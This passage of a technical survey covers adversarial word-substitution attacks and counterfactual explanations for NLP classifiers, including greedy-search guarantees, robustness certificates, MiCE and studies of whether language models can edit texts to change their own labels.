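Part of the advantage comes from randomly switching off 5 per cent of the network's units even during testing, because the resulting noise could hide the gain from a single replacement. The limit of 20 per cent is also generous compared with the flipping sets described earlier, since it allows 20 changes in a 100-word review. Like LIME-C and SHAP-C, the algorithm can return a set that isn't minimal.

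### When greedy search has a guarantee

Let f(S) be the highest score for the target label that an attacker can reach by replacing only words in S. The function f is submodular if a replacement never adds more to the score after other replacements than before them. In that case, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest gain in score possible with a fixed number of replacements. Lei and colleagues give conditions under which f is submodular for two kinds of network.

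The first is a convolutional network, in which each filter computes a number for every short window of words and passes on only the largest. Suppose a filter's largest value is 1, and two replacements in different windows would produce values of 3 and 4. The second replacement raises the largest value by 3 on its own, but by only 1 after the first. The theorem assumes that the windows don't overlap, that no filter has a negative weight in the final score, and that no allowed replacement lowers any filter's response. It also leaves out the dropout and softmax layers that such networks normally have.

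These conditions are not quite enough. For example, a filter over a window of two words could output max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where xᵢ is 1 if the attacker has replaced word i and 0 otherwise. Replacing either word alone adds nothing, but replacing both adds 1, so the second replacement adds more than the first.

The property can also fail when the attacker has several replacements to choose from for a word, even with windows of one word. Suppose the score is the sum of three filters, A, B and C, all starting at 0. Replacing word 1 can raise either A and B to 1 each, or C to 1.5. Replacing word 2 raises A to 1, and replacing word 3 raises B to 1. If the attacker can change only word 1, the best score is 2, and allowing word 3 as well raises it to 2.5. If the attacker can change words 1 and 2, the best score is 2.5, and allowing word 3 as well raises it to 3.5. Adding word 3 therefore raises the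 best score by 0.5 for the smaller set and by 1 for the larger one.

The argument holds if each window contains one word and each word has one allowed replacement. With several replacements per word, a greedy search that adds one replacement at a time still achieves at least half of the largest possible gain, by a classical result.

The second theorem covers a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word and updates a hidden state. It requires a hidden state that is a single number, positive weights, and an activation function that never decreases and flattens out as its input grows, which excludes ReLU. A replacement early in the text then has less effect if replacements later in the text have already pushed the network into the flatter region.

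Neither theorem applies to the networks that Lei and colleagues attacked. Their convolutional network used three-word windows, and their recurrent network was an LSTM with 512 hidden units. The theorems help explain why greedy search might work well, but they don't guarantee the experimental results.

The guarantee also applies to the score, while an explanation has to change the label. Suppose the best five replacements raise the score just enough to change the label. If the score is submodular, five greedy replacements achieve at least 67 per cent of that gain, and ten achieve at least 89 per cent. Even 23 guarantee only 99 per cent, which may not be enough to change the label.

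### Whether the meaning survives

Most attacks use an automatic filter to select replacements that preserve the meaning, but people often judge that the meaning has changed. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two synonym-substitution attacks and found that the altered texts often meant something different and that 38 per cent of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. They then used surveys to find how similar word and sentence embeddings had to be before people agreed that the meaning was the same. When they tightened the filters accordingly, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

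Later studies found similar problems in other attacks. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, reports that four common ways of choosing replacements produce many words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One reason is that attacks using WordNet, a database of synonyms, choose replacements without checking which sense of the word is meant. For example, replacing "warm" with "tepid" roughly preserves the meaning in a description of bathwater, but turns praise into criticism in a film review.

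Asking a language model for words that fit the context doesn't ensure that they preserve the meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit equally well in "a … film". For every attack tested in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the context.

A substitution can change a sentence's meaning without changing its correct label, so the results of a human evaluation depend on what people are asked to judge. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of sentences from 100 successful attacks. They found that 71 per cent of the sentences the attack had identified as vulnerable kept the same sentiment after the synonym substitution. For the other 29 per cent, the annotators' judgement changed too, so the classifier may have been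 right to change its label.

For some tasks, people can't tell by reading an altered text whether its correct label has changed. Lei and colleagues asked five people to label original and altered texts. Their full attack paraphrased whole sentences as well as substituting words. By majority vote, the five labelled all the altered Yelp reviews correctly, but only half of the altered news articles. Guessing would also get half right if real and fake articles were equally common, so the news result provides no evidence that the alterations preserved whatever made an article real or fake.

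Recent attacks still make questionable substitutions. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes replacing "Congress" with "Senate" in a news item as a subtle change. The change probably leaves the topic the same, so a new topic label would be a mistake, but it alters the item's factual claim.

### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

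An explanation such as "the review would have been negative if 'gripping' had been 'dull'" comes from the same kind of search as an attack. When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, they described an adversarial example as a counterfactual under another name. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also consider the two formally equivalent, but argue that a counterfactual is explanatory because of what its features mean. People can understand "a higher salary" as a reason, but not a change to hundreds of pixel values.

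Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, made the mathematical comparison precise. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest change that brings the score to 0, measured by ordinary straight-line distance, is

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

With suitable settings, Wachter and colleagues' method and two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, all give this answer. Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on neural networks trained on tables of data about income and bail decisions. For each method, they ranked the features by how much it changed them. The average correlation between the rankings from Wachter and colleagues' method and those from the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97. They also tested an explanation method and an attack that both use a generative model to keep their outputs realistic.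 The rankings from these two had correlations of 0.98 and above with each other, but only 0.63 to 0.74 with those from the methods that don't use a generative model. Whether a method used a generative model to constrain its output therefore affected the rankings more than whether it was designed for explanation or attack.

The formula doesn't apply directly to text because it can change word counts by fractions. For the toy text, it would remove 0.61 of "superb" and 0.30 of "gripping" and add 0.15 of "slow". When only whole words can change, an explanation method and an attack solve the same problem if they allow the same replacements and count changes the same way.

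Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ despite their shared mathematics. A classifier that correctly labels every input that has a correct label still has counterfactuals, because a slightly different input can belong to a different class and get a different label, but it has no adversarial examples, because it misclassifies nothing. Freiesleben therefore requires an adversarial example to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

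His second distinction is that a counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. A more distant counterfactual may include irrelevant changes that look like causes, as the flipping set {superb, but} did. A more distant adversarial example may even work better against other classifiers.

Freiesleben rejects defining counterfactuals and adversarial examples by their purpose, because people can use a counterfactual to deceive a system and an adversarial example to understand it. He also rejects Browne and Swift's criterion, since researchers have built both attacks on tabular data with meaningful features and counterfactual explanations for images.

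We can try all these criteria on the toy text and the version with "dull" in place of "gripping". Suppose the classifier has also learned a weight of −2 for "enthralling", perhaps because the word happened to occur in negative reviews. Replacing "gripping" with either "dull" or "enthralling" gives a score of −0.5.

| Criterion | "gripping" → "dull" | "gripping" → "enthralling" |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change the label? | Yes | Yes |
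| Is it as small as possible? | Yes, one word | Yes, one word |
| Is its purpose to explain or deceive? | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |
| Does it keep the meaning? | No | Yes |
| Is the new label a mistake? | Debatable | Yes |

Under Freiesleben's definitions, the "enthralling" version is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. The "dull" version is a counterfactual, but it is adversarial only if readers would still call a film good when it is "superb", "warm" and "clever" but also "dull" and "slow". Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no agreed correct label. For those inputs, we can't use his criterion to decide whether an edit is adversarial, but we can still use the meaning constraint.

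The classifier's scores are identical in the two columns, so an algorithm that has access only to the classifier can't distinguish the cases. A person has to judge the meaning or the correct label. Interpreting flipping sets requires the same judgement. Deleting "superb" leaves "gripping warm clever but slow", which many readers would still consider positive, so the minimum flipping set may itself reveal a mistake by the classifier. The set correctly describes the classifier's behaviour, but it may not convince a person who wants a good reason for the original label.

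### Certificates as lower bounds

A successful attack that changes five words proves that the smallest successful substitution changes at most five. To prove that it changes more than r words, we need a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change of r or fewer words alters the label. Every explanation that consists of allowed changes must then contain at least r + 1 words, so an attack that succeeds with exactly r + 1 has found a minimum.

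For a linear classifier with two labels, we get a certificate by adding up the r largest falls in score. With the four near-synonyms in the toy example, the two largest falls add up to 3. This is less than the score of 3.5, so no two replacements can change the label, and the three-word solution is a minimum.

Neural networks need other methods. One is to calculate bounds on the network's output as each word's vector varies within a box that covers its allowed replacements. La Malfa and colleagues took their boxes from 2019 robustness work by Jia and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. If the bounds rule out a change of label, no substitution explanation exists, however many words are replaced. If the bounds are too loose, the method can't prove this even when no allowed substitutions would change the label.

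Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network by changing the classifier. Take a text of n words, keep k of them at random, mask the rest and classify the result. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that occurs most often over all the possible samples. Let p be the share of samples that get the original label. If an attacker changes r words, a sample stays the same when it contains none of them, which happens with probability

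q = (n − k)/n × (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) × …, with r factors.

At most a share 1 − q of the samples can change their label. With two labels, the smoothed classifier's output is therefore safe if p − (1 − q) is above 0.5.

If a text has 100 words and each sample keeps ten, q is 0.584 when r is 5 and 0.522 when r is 6. If p is 0.95, the left-hand side is 0.534 for five changes and 0.472 for six. So five changes of any kind can't alter the label, and every substitution explanation needs at least six words.

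We can prove a much higher bound for deletion, because an attacker who can only delete words can't add new evidence for the other label. Suppose the classifier receives only the ten kept words, run together without masks. After an attacker deletes r words, the possible samples are exactly the original samples that contained none of the deleted words. At least a share (p − (1 − q))/q of these get the original label. With p again at 0.95, this lower bound is 0.539 for 19 deletions and 0.474 for 20, so every flipping set has at least 20 words.

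These certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, which uses at most ten words at a time and may be less accurate than the original. A developer also has to estimate p from a limited number of samples, so the bound holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

Developers can also make attacks harder by training on altered texts. Lei and colleagues added adversarial examples with corrected labels to the training data, and their LSTM's accuracy on attacked Yelp reviews rose from 30.0 to 46.7 per cent. Such training does not prove that any particular text is safe from attack.

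A robustness certificate for r words rules out explanations of up to r words only when they use replacements the certificate allows, so a robust classifier can still have short explanations. For example, a good sentiment classifier could keep its label when any number of words are replaced with true synonyms, but change it when "gripping" becomes "dull".

### Explanations and counterexamples for a whole classifier

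The hitting-set duality described earlier relates the sufficient and contrastive sets of a single document. Ignatiev and colleagues contrast it with a 2019 result that relates explanations to adversarial examples for the classifier as a whole. In that result, an explanation is any prime implicant of a label (a minimal list of feature values that guarantees it), and a counterexample is a prime implicant of a different label. The explanations are exactly the minimal lists that contradict every counterexample by giving at least one of its features a different value.

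To prove this, first suppose that an explanation and a counterexample don't contradict each other. Some input then matches both and must have two different labels, which is impossible. Conversely, suppose that a list contradicts every counterexample, but some input matching the list gets a different label. The values of that input guarantee its label, so they include a counterexample. The input matches both the list and this counterexample, so the two don't contradict each other, contrary to the assumption. The list therefore guarantees the label.

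For the toy classifier, let each of its original six words be either present or absent. These are all the explanations of the positive label and all the counterexamples:

| Guarantees positive | Guarantees negative |
|---|---|
| "superb" and "gripping" present | "superb" and "gripping" absent |
| "superb" and "warm" present | "superb" and "warm" absent |
| "superb" and "clever" present | "superb" and "clever" absent |
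| "superb" present, "slow" absent | "superb" absent, "slow" present |
| "gripping", "warm" and "clever" present, "slow" absent | "gripping", "warm" and "clever" absent, "slow" present |

The first explanation contradicts the first four counterexamples on "superb" and the last on "gripping". The first three explanations are the minimal fully sufficient sets of the toy text. The other two explanations don't apply to the toy text because it contains "slow".

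A counterexample in this sense doesn't have to be close to any particular text, and its label doesn't have to be wrong. To find an adversarial example, we would still have to look for a text that matches a counterexample, differs from the original in only a few words, and would get the same label as the original if a person judged it.

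## Counterfactual edits and language models that explain themselves

A counterfactual edit is a rewritten version of a text that gets a different label. It can add and delete words as well as replace them, and unlike an adversarial substitution, it may change the meaning. According to McAleese and Keane, researchers generally agree that a good one has three properties:

- Validity: the classifier gives the edited text a different label.
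- Closeness, which they call sparsity: the edit changes as little as possible.
- Plausibility: the edited text reads like the texts the classifier normally receives.

Two of these demands are easy to satisfy at the expense of the third. Suppose the words of the toy text appear in the phrase "a superb, gripping film, warm and clever but slow". Words outside the toy vocabulary have no weight, so the score is still 3.5 and the label is positive. "Dull" again has a weight of −2.

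| Edited text | Words changed | Score | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a superb, gripping film, warm and clever but dull" | 1 | 2.5 | The label stays positive |
| "a slow, gripping film, warm and clever but slow" | 1 | −1.5 | The phrase no longer makes sense |
| "a dull, clumsy film, cold and confused but short" | 5 | −5.5 | Almost all the content is different |
| "a decent, gripping film, warm and clever but slow" | 1 | −0.5 | None |

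The third edit shows only that the classifier recognises a bad review. The last edit is much more informative, because it shows that the label depended on praise stronger than "decent". It is also harder to find, because it needs a word that fits the sentence and moves the score just past the threshold.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes choosing a counterfactual as a trade-off between conflicting criteria. It finds no clear guidelines on which quality measure to use, beyond checking validity.

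### Measuring how close an edit is

The simplest measure of closeness is the number of words changed. For texts of different lengths, the usual version is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Researchers divide this distance by a text length so that they can compare long and short texts. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) divides by the number of words in the original, while *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) divides by the length of the longer text.

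The choice of which length to divide by matters when an edit adds words. Changing "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie" takes one replacement, so the distance is 1/4 = 0.25 either way. Changing the original to "I was not fond of the film" takes two replacements and three insertions, so the distance is 5/4 = 1.25 if we divide by the original length and 5/7 ≈ 0.71 if we divide by the longer one.

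Another measure is the cosine similarity between two vectors, one for each text, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. It is meant to compare meaning instead of wording, so it might rate "I hated the movie" and "I was not fond of the film" as about equally close to the original.

These measures give the distance to one edit that worked, but a closer one might have worked too. An edit that changes a single word is always the smallest possible, because no edit can change fewer words. To prove that a longer edit is the smallest possible, we need either a lower bound, such as the robustness certificates in the previous section provide, or a way to check every closer text.

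### MiCE: training an editor

MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, uses a second neural network to rewrite parts of the text. This editor is a version of T5, a language model that has learned to fill gaps. MiCE first trains the editor to associate words with labels:

1. Take a text and its label, and use the gradient to measure how sensitive the classifier's score for that label is to each token.
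2. Mask the most sensitive tokens. The share to mask is a random number between 20 and 55 per cent.
3. Put the label in front of the masked text, and train the editor to restore the missing words.

To change a label, MiCE puts the new label in front of the text instead of the old one. It then searches for a successful edit:

1. Mask a share of the tokens, again starting with the most sensitive.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways, and classify each result.
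3. Repeat with other shares between 0 and 55 per cent, using a binary search with four levels to look for the smallest share that is enough.
4. If no edit gets the new label, keep the three most promising texts and edit them again, for up to three rounds in total.

The first round produces up to 4 × 15 = 60 texts, and each later round produces up to 180. Editing one film review took about 15 seconds on average.

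Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers based on RoBERTa. It changed the predicted label of all 5,000 IMDB film reviews in the test, with an average word edit distance of 17.3 per cent of the original length. It changed the label of 99.2 per cent of newsgroup posts, with an average distance of 26.1 per cent, and the predicted answer to 91.5 per cent of multiple-choice questions about a passage, with an average distance of 33.1 per cent.

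The main benefit of training the editor was smaller edits. Without it, an ordinary T5 model still changed 99.5 per cent of the IMDB labels, but the distance rose to 36.0 per cent. Masking random tokens during training instead of the most sensitive ones gave a distance of 25.7 per cent. Almost any editor can change a sentiment label with enough attempts, so a high success rate is weak evidence of good edits.

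Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not minimal in the strict sense used for flipping sets, which they attribute to the amount of computation the search would need. But at a distance of 17.3 per cent, a 200-word review has only about 35 changes, so undoing them one at a time would take about 35 tests. Some of the partly restored texts would be ungrammatical, so the check might produce edits that are closer to the original but less plausible.

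They also compared MiCE's edits with human edits written to reverse a review's sentiment. On 76 reviews where the human edit also changed the classifier's label, the edit distance averaged 14.9 per cent for people and 17.9 per cent for MiCE. But MiCE changed only 29.8 per cent of the words that people had changed. This may be partly because a human edit has to reverse the opinion in the review, while a MiCE edit only has to change the label.

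In one edit, MiCE changed the rating in a positive review from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier labelled the result negative although the text was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues also examined the 902 edits with a distance of at most 5 per cent. When the new label was negative, four of the five words that MiCE removed most disproportionately were ratings ("10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9"). The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score at the end of a review, and the small edits made this easy to notice.

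### Searching for an edit without retraining

MiCE needs the classifier's gradients, and its editor may need retraining if a user wants a different kind of closeness. Gilo and Markovitch's *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2024, first appeared in 2022) describes a program that needs only the classifier's probabilities and lets the user choose the distance measure without retraining.

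The search starts from the original text and repeatedly changes one word. It can delete a word, fill a gap with a language model trained on texts with the target label, or substitute a word that is unusually common in those texts. For sentiment, it can also use antonyms. It discards a candidate if a language model finds it much less natural than the original. The program decides which candidate to develop next by choosing the one with the lowest value of

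(1 − w) × g + w × h,

where g is the distance from the original and h measures how far the classifier still is from the new label. If the new label needs a probability of 0.5 and the candidate has 0.2, h is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6.

At first w is 1, so the program ignores distance and looks for any text that gets the new label. It then repeatedly halves w and searches again, giving more weight to closeness each time. If candidate A has g = 0.1 and h = 0.6, and candidate B has g = 0.4 and h = 0.2, B ranks higher when w is 1 or 0.5, but A ranks higher when w is 0.25. The program can stop at any time and return the closest text it has found with the new label. If it finds nothing better, it returns the nearest text in the training data that has that label.

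The best text the search finds may not be the closest one that exists. This type of search guarantees the closest text only if h never overestimates the remaining distance, and Gilo and Markovitch acknowledge that their h doesn't meet this condition.

They compared their program with MiCE on the same RoBERTa sentiment classifier. Each cell of the table lists the distance for their program first and for MiCE second. The last column compares the grammatical structure of the sentences.

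| Reviews | Word edits | Embeddings | Grammatical structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.560 / 0.266 | 0.066 / 0.084 | 0.121 / 0.351 |
| Amazon | 0.448 / 0.320 | 0.087 / 0.106 | 0.144 / 0.386 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.207 / 0.256 | 0.043 / 0.110 | 0.222 / 0.336 |

On the Yelp and Amazon reviews, MiCE changed fewer words, while the search produced closer texts by the other two measures. Which method makes smaller edits therefore depends on how we measure size. The search had an advantage because it minimised whichever distance was being tested. It was also allowed about 2,000 calls to language models, compared with an estimated 1,080 for MiCE.

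A third approach, latent-space optimisation, adjusts the numbers that represent a text's words, called embeddings, until the classifier's label changes. CLOSS, which the previous section compared with HotFlip, is named after this approach, and its full version starts with this step. The adjusted embeddings generally don't correspond to real words, so a language model converts them into likely words for each position, and a beam search combines these into an edit. McAleese and Keane describe a simpler version that skips the adjustment. It fails more often but produces more natural text. They used the simpler version in their experiments, so its high success rate is not evidence for latent-space optimisation.

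### Asking a language model to edit for another classifier

General-purpose language models made it possible to get an edit by asking for one. McAleese and Keane compared two such methods with three older ones, using BERT as the classifier. The first dataset contained sentences from film reviews. The second, QNLI, paired questions with sentences, and the classifier had to decide whether each sentence answered its question. The perplexity in the table measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the edited text, so lower values mean more natural language.

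| Method | Film reviews: label changed | Similarity | Perplexity | QNLI: label changed | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, direct request | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, important words first | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

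Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. The two GPT-4-Turbo methods come from the FIZLE framework. One prompts the model for the edit directly, and the other first prompts it to identify the words that matter and then to change as few of them as possible.

The language models wrote more natural text, but on QNLI they usually failed to change BERT's label. McAleese and Keane attribute this to the models' lack of access to the classifier's gradients, but lack of feedback may matter just as much. HotFlip and CLOSS try many substitutions on BERT before choosing one, while GPT-4-Turbo wrote its edit from a prompt alone. A language model that could test several edits on the classifier might come much closer to their success rate.

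GPT-4-Turbo and BERT are both old models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Language models now often do the classification themselves, and a user can ask the same model for both a label and an edit that would change it. A model might seem likely to be better at finding edits that change its own label than GPT-4-Turbo is at finding edits that change BERT's.

### Editing a text to change one's own label

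Researchers test such self-explanations by asking the model to label a text and then edit it so that the model would give a different label. The model then labels the edited text in a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier steps. If the label hasn't changed, the explanation was false. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, credit Madsen, Chandar and Reddy with introducing self-generated counterfactuals in 2024.

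Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran this test on seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets covering sentiment, decisions about people, the relation between two sentences, and school mathematics. The models could usually produce an edit, and in most cases it got the intended label. But success varied greatly between tasks, and in mathematics most models succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time.

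The mathematics task was harder because the edit had to produce a specific number. In one problem about a box of sweets, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26. Such a failure may be due to poor arithmetic as much as to poor self-knowledge.

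Using a new conversation for the third step proved essential. In a task that asked whether a person earned more than $50,000, Llama 3.3 70B gave its edits the intended label 67 per cent of the time in a new conversation, but 99 per cent of the time when the earlier steps were visible. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 53 and 99 per cent. A user who checks an explanation by asking a follow-up question in the same chat would therefore get misleading confirmation.

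Successful edits also varied in size. On the income task, their average edit distance was 5 per cent for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, 9 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 32 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. We can't tell from these figures whether any of the edits were larger than necessary, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked.

### Changing the label and editing little

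Mayne and colleagues measured the smallest edit exactly by using tables of data small enough to list every possible case. They turned each row into a short text. The income task, for example, described people by age and level of education, and its 80 ages and 24 levels gave 1,920 possible cases. The other two tasks, predicting house prices and heart disease, had 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The model labelled every case, so the researchers could find the nearest one with the other label.

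They used Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each feature as a fraction of its range and averages these fractions. If a house has four features and the number of bedrooms can be from 1 to 5, changing it from 1 to 3 gives a distance of 0.5/4 = 0.125. An edit's excess distance is

distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest case with the other label.

Seven models produced an edit for every case, once with no instruction about size and once when told to make the smallest change that would work. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3. Where a cell has three numbers, they are for income, house prices and heart disease.

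| | No instruction about size | Smallest change requested |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 100% | about 40% |
| Average excess distance of successful edits | 0.16 / 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Smallest possible edit found | 4.3% / 0% / 0% | 26.2% / 23.9% / 17.5% |

Without the instruction, o3 changed far more than it needed to. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest value available for every feature in 46 per cent of cases (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet). The resulting explanation is true, but it shows only that o3 considers a huge house expensive.

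With the instruction, o3 usually changed too little. The excess distances cover only the edits that worked, so their low values make the edits look better than they were. Mayne and colleagues point out that a model that edits too cautiously can still succeed when the original case is already close to the boundary.

The other models showed the same trade-off. On the income task, the average share of edits that changed the label fell from 97.1 to 36.3 per cent when the prompt asked for the smallest change. Across all models and tasks, the share that were the smallest possible rose only from 2.9 to 14.9 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B gave similar results in further tests with three other distance measures, a higher temperature (which makes outputs more random) and 20 rewordings of each prompt.

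Mayne and colleagues considered three possible causes. The first was that a model's labels might be too unstable for it to predict. But when they reworded the classification prompt 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 per cent of its failed edits failed every time. The second was that models might not understand the distance measure. But the reasoning models correctly picked the nearest of four houses 98 to 100 per cent of the time and still had the same difficulty with the edits.

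The remaining possible cause is that the models cannot predict their own labels. None of 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 addressed whether an edit would change the model's own answer. They read as though the task were to guess the behaviour of some other classifier. A more detailed prompt that told the model to predict its own response to each candidate edit raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. Mayne and colleagues suggest that standard training gives models no incentive to learn to predict their own answers in other conversations, but they leave open whether different training could teach them to do so.

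A program can get around this problem by testing the edits. Suppose a model labels a house of 2,000 square feet cheap and an otherwise identical one of 10,000 square feet expensive. The program can run the model on a house halfway between them, then keep halving the interval that contains the change. After seven halvings, the interval is only about 60 square feet wide. This reliably locates a change of label, though a smaller edit to another feature might also change the label. The explanation then comes from the model's observed labels instead of its description of itself.

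### Larger models and guided prompts

More recently, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that larger models are much better at editing a text so that their own label for it changes. They tested four LLaMA-3 models and six Qwen-2.5 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

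The rank correlation between model size and the share of edits that changed the label was 0.87, where 1 would mean that larger models always did better. That share rose by an average of 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, but most of the gain came between very small models and moderately small ones. With the simplest prompt, the success rate of the LLaMA models on film reviews rose from 3.0 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 79.9 per cent at 8 billion, but only to 82.4 per cent at 70 billion.

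Dehghanighobadi and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, with smaller models generally succeeding more often, but some of their results don't fit it. On the income task, the smaller Mistral model succeeded 68 per cent of the time and the larger one 53 per cent. In the Llama family, however, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 6 per cent of the time and the 70-billion-parameter model 67 per cent.

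Kalyvas and colleagues also compared three prompts. In the baseline prompt, they asked for a minimal edit that would get the opposite label. A second version kept the original classification in the conversation while the model wrote its edit. In the third, rationale-guided prompt, they first asked the model which words had caused its label and then told it to change only a few of those words.

In one of their examples, guidance shortens the edit from seven word changes to three. The original text is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The baseline edit is "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", and the guided edit is "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience".

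The guided prompt produced the closest edits in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Its edits also best matched the evidence marked by human annotators in 15 of the 20. But keeping the classification in the conversation had the highest success rate at changing the label in 12 of the 20. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that guided prompts can make explanations look more convincing while making them less faithful to the model's behaviour.

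The guided prompt had a higher success rate than the baseline in 11 of 20 combinations, but a lower one than the version with the classification in the conversation in 13. Compared with the baseline, guidance most clearly reduced success in the three largest Qwen models, on both tasks. For the largest, with 72 billion parameters, success on film reviews fell from 94.0 to 82.9 per cent, while closeness rose from 0.780 to 0.887. Many of the smaller models, which had more trouble changing their labels without guidance, did better with it.

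All three prompts asked for minimal edits, yet the larger models succeeded far more often than the models in Mayne and colleagues' experiment did with a similar instruction. The tasks may explain much of the difference. Changing someone's age by one year usually doesn't change the label, whereas replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes the sentiment a lot with only one word. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how close each edit was to the original text, not how far it exceeded the smallest successful edit, and they caution that their edits may not be the smallest possible. Their results therefore don't show that larger models avoid the trade-off.

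These studies used models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The effect of model size suggests that newer models would change their labels more reliably. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between how capable a model was in general and how well it did on their task, and o3, the most capable model they tested, still had the problem.

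### Using an edit to find the decisive words

Writing a counterfactual edit could also help a model identify which words in the original text mattered most. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, tested this on LLaMA3-70B and GPT-4o with 100 reviews from each of three datasets. In the direct method, the model labelled a review and named the most important words. In the parallel method, it first wrote a counterfactual edit and then named the words after comparing the two texts. In the sequential method, it named the words, wrote the edit and could then revise its list.

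To score a list, they masked its words in the review and asked the same model to fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. The list succeeded if the model's label changed. When LLaMA3-70B had to name two words in film-review sentences, its lists succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the direct method and 90 per cent with the parallel one, which was the largest gain. Across 16 comparisons, the parallel method was never worse than the direct one, but its average advantage was only 2.4 percentage points. The sequential method was less consistent and did up to 8 points worse than the direct method on short product reviews.

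The test also has a weakness, because a model can fill any gap with a strongly negative phrase, which might change the text's label even if the missing word had contributed nothing. This is most likely in short texts. The product reviews averaged about 11 words, and when the models named three of them, every method succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time. A comparison with three randomly chosen words would show how much of that success came from naming the right words.

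## Whether small word sets show what the classifier relied on

Someone who learns that removing "superb" changes a review's label will probably conclude that the classifier relied on "superb". The argument runs as follows:

1. The label changed when these words went.
2. Nothing else relevant changed.
3. Therefore the label rested on these words.

Anyone with access to the classifier can check the first premise by removing the words and running it again. Martens and Provost note that their explanations are always correct in this technical sense. The second premise is less certain, because removing words also damages the text, and the classifier may be reacting to that damage. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion can mislead, because other words may have supported the label just as strongly.

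### Fragments that keep the label

Classifiers can behave strangely on text with words removed. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction, which removes the least important word from a text, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats this as long as the model's prediction stays the same. The remaining fragment is a keep-only sufficient set, so we might expect it to contain the words that mattered most.

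"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" tests three tasks with paired inputs and shortens only one input of each pair: the question about a paragraph, the second of two sentences in SNLI, and the question about an image. The shortened inputs averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words, depending on the task. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

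Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples from each task, all of which the model had answered correctly. One group saw the full inputs and another saw the fragments. The last column of the table shows the workers' accuracy on new fragments that Feng and colleagues produced after retraining the models.

| Task | Full input | Fragment | Fragment after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
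| SNLI: second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI: neither follows nor contradicts | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI: second sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Questions about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

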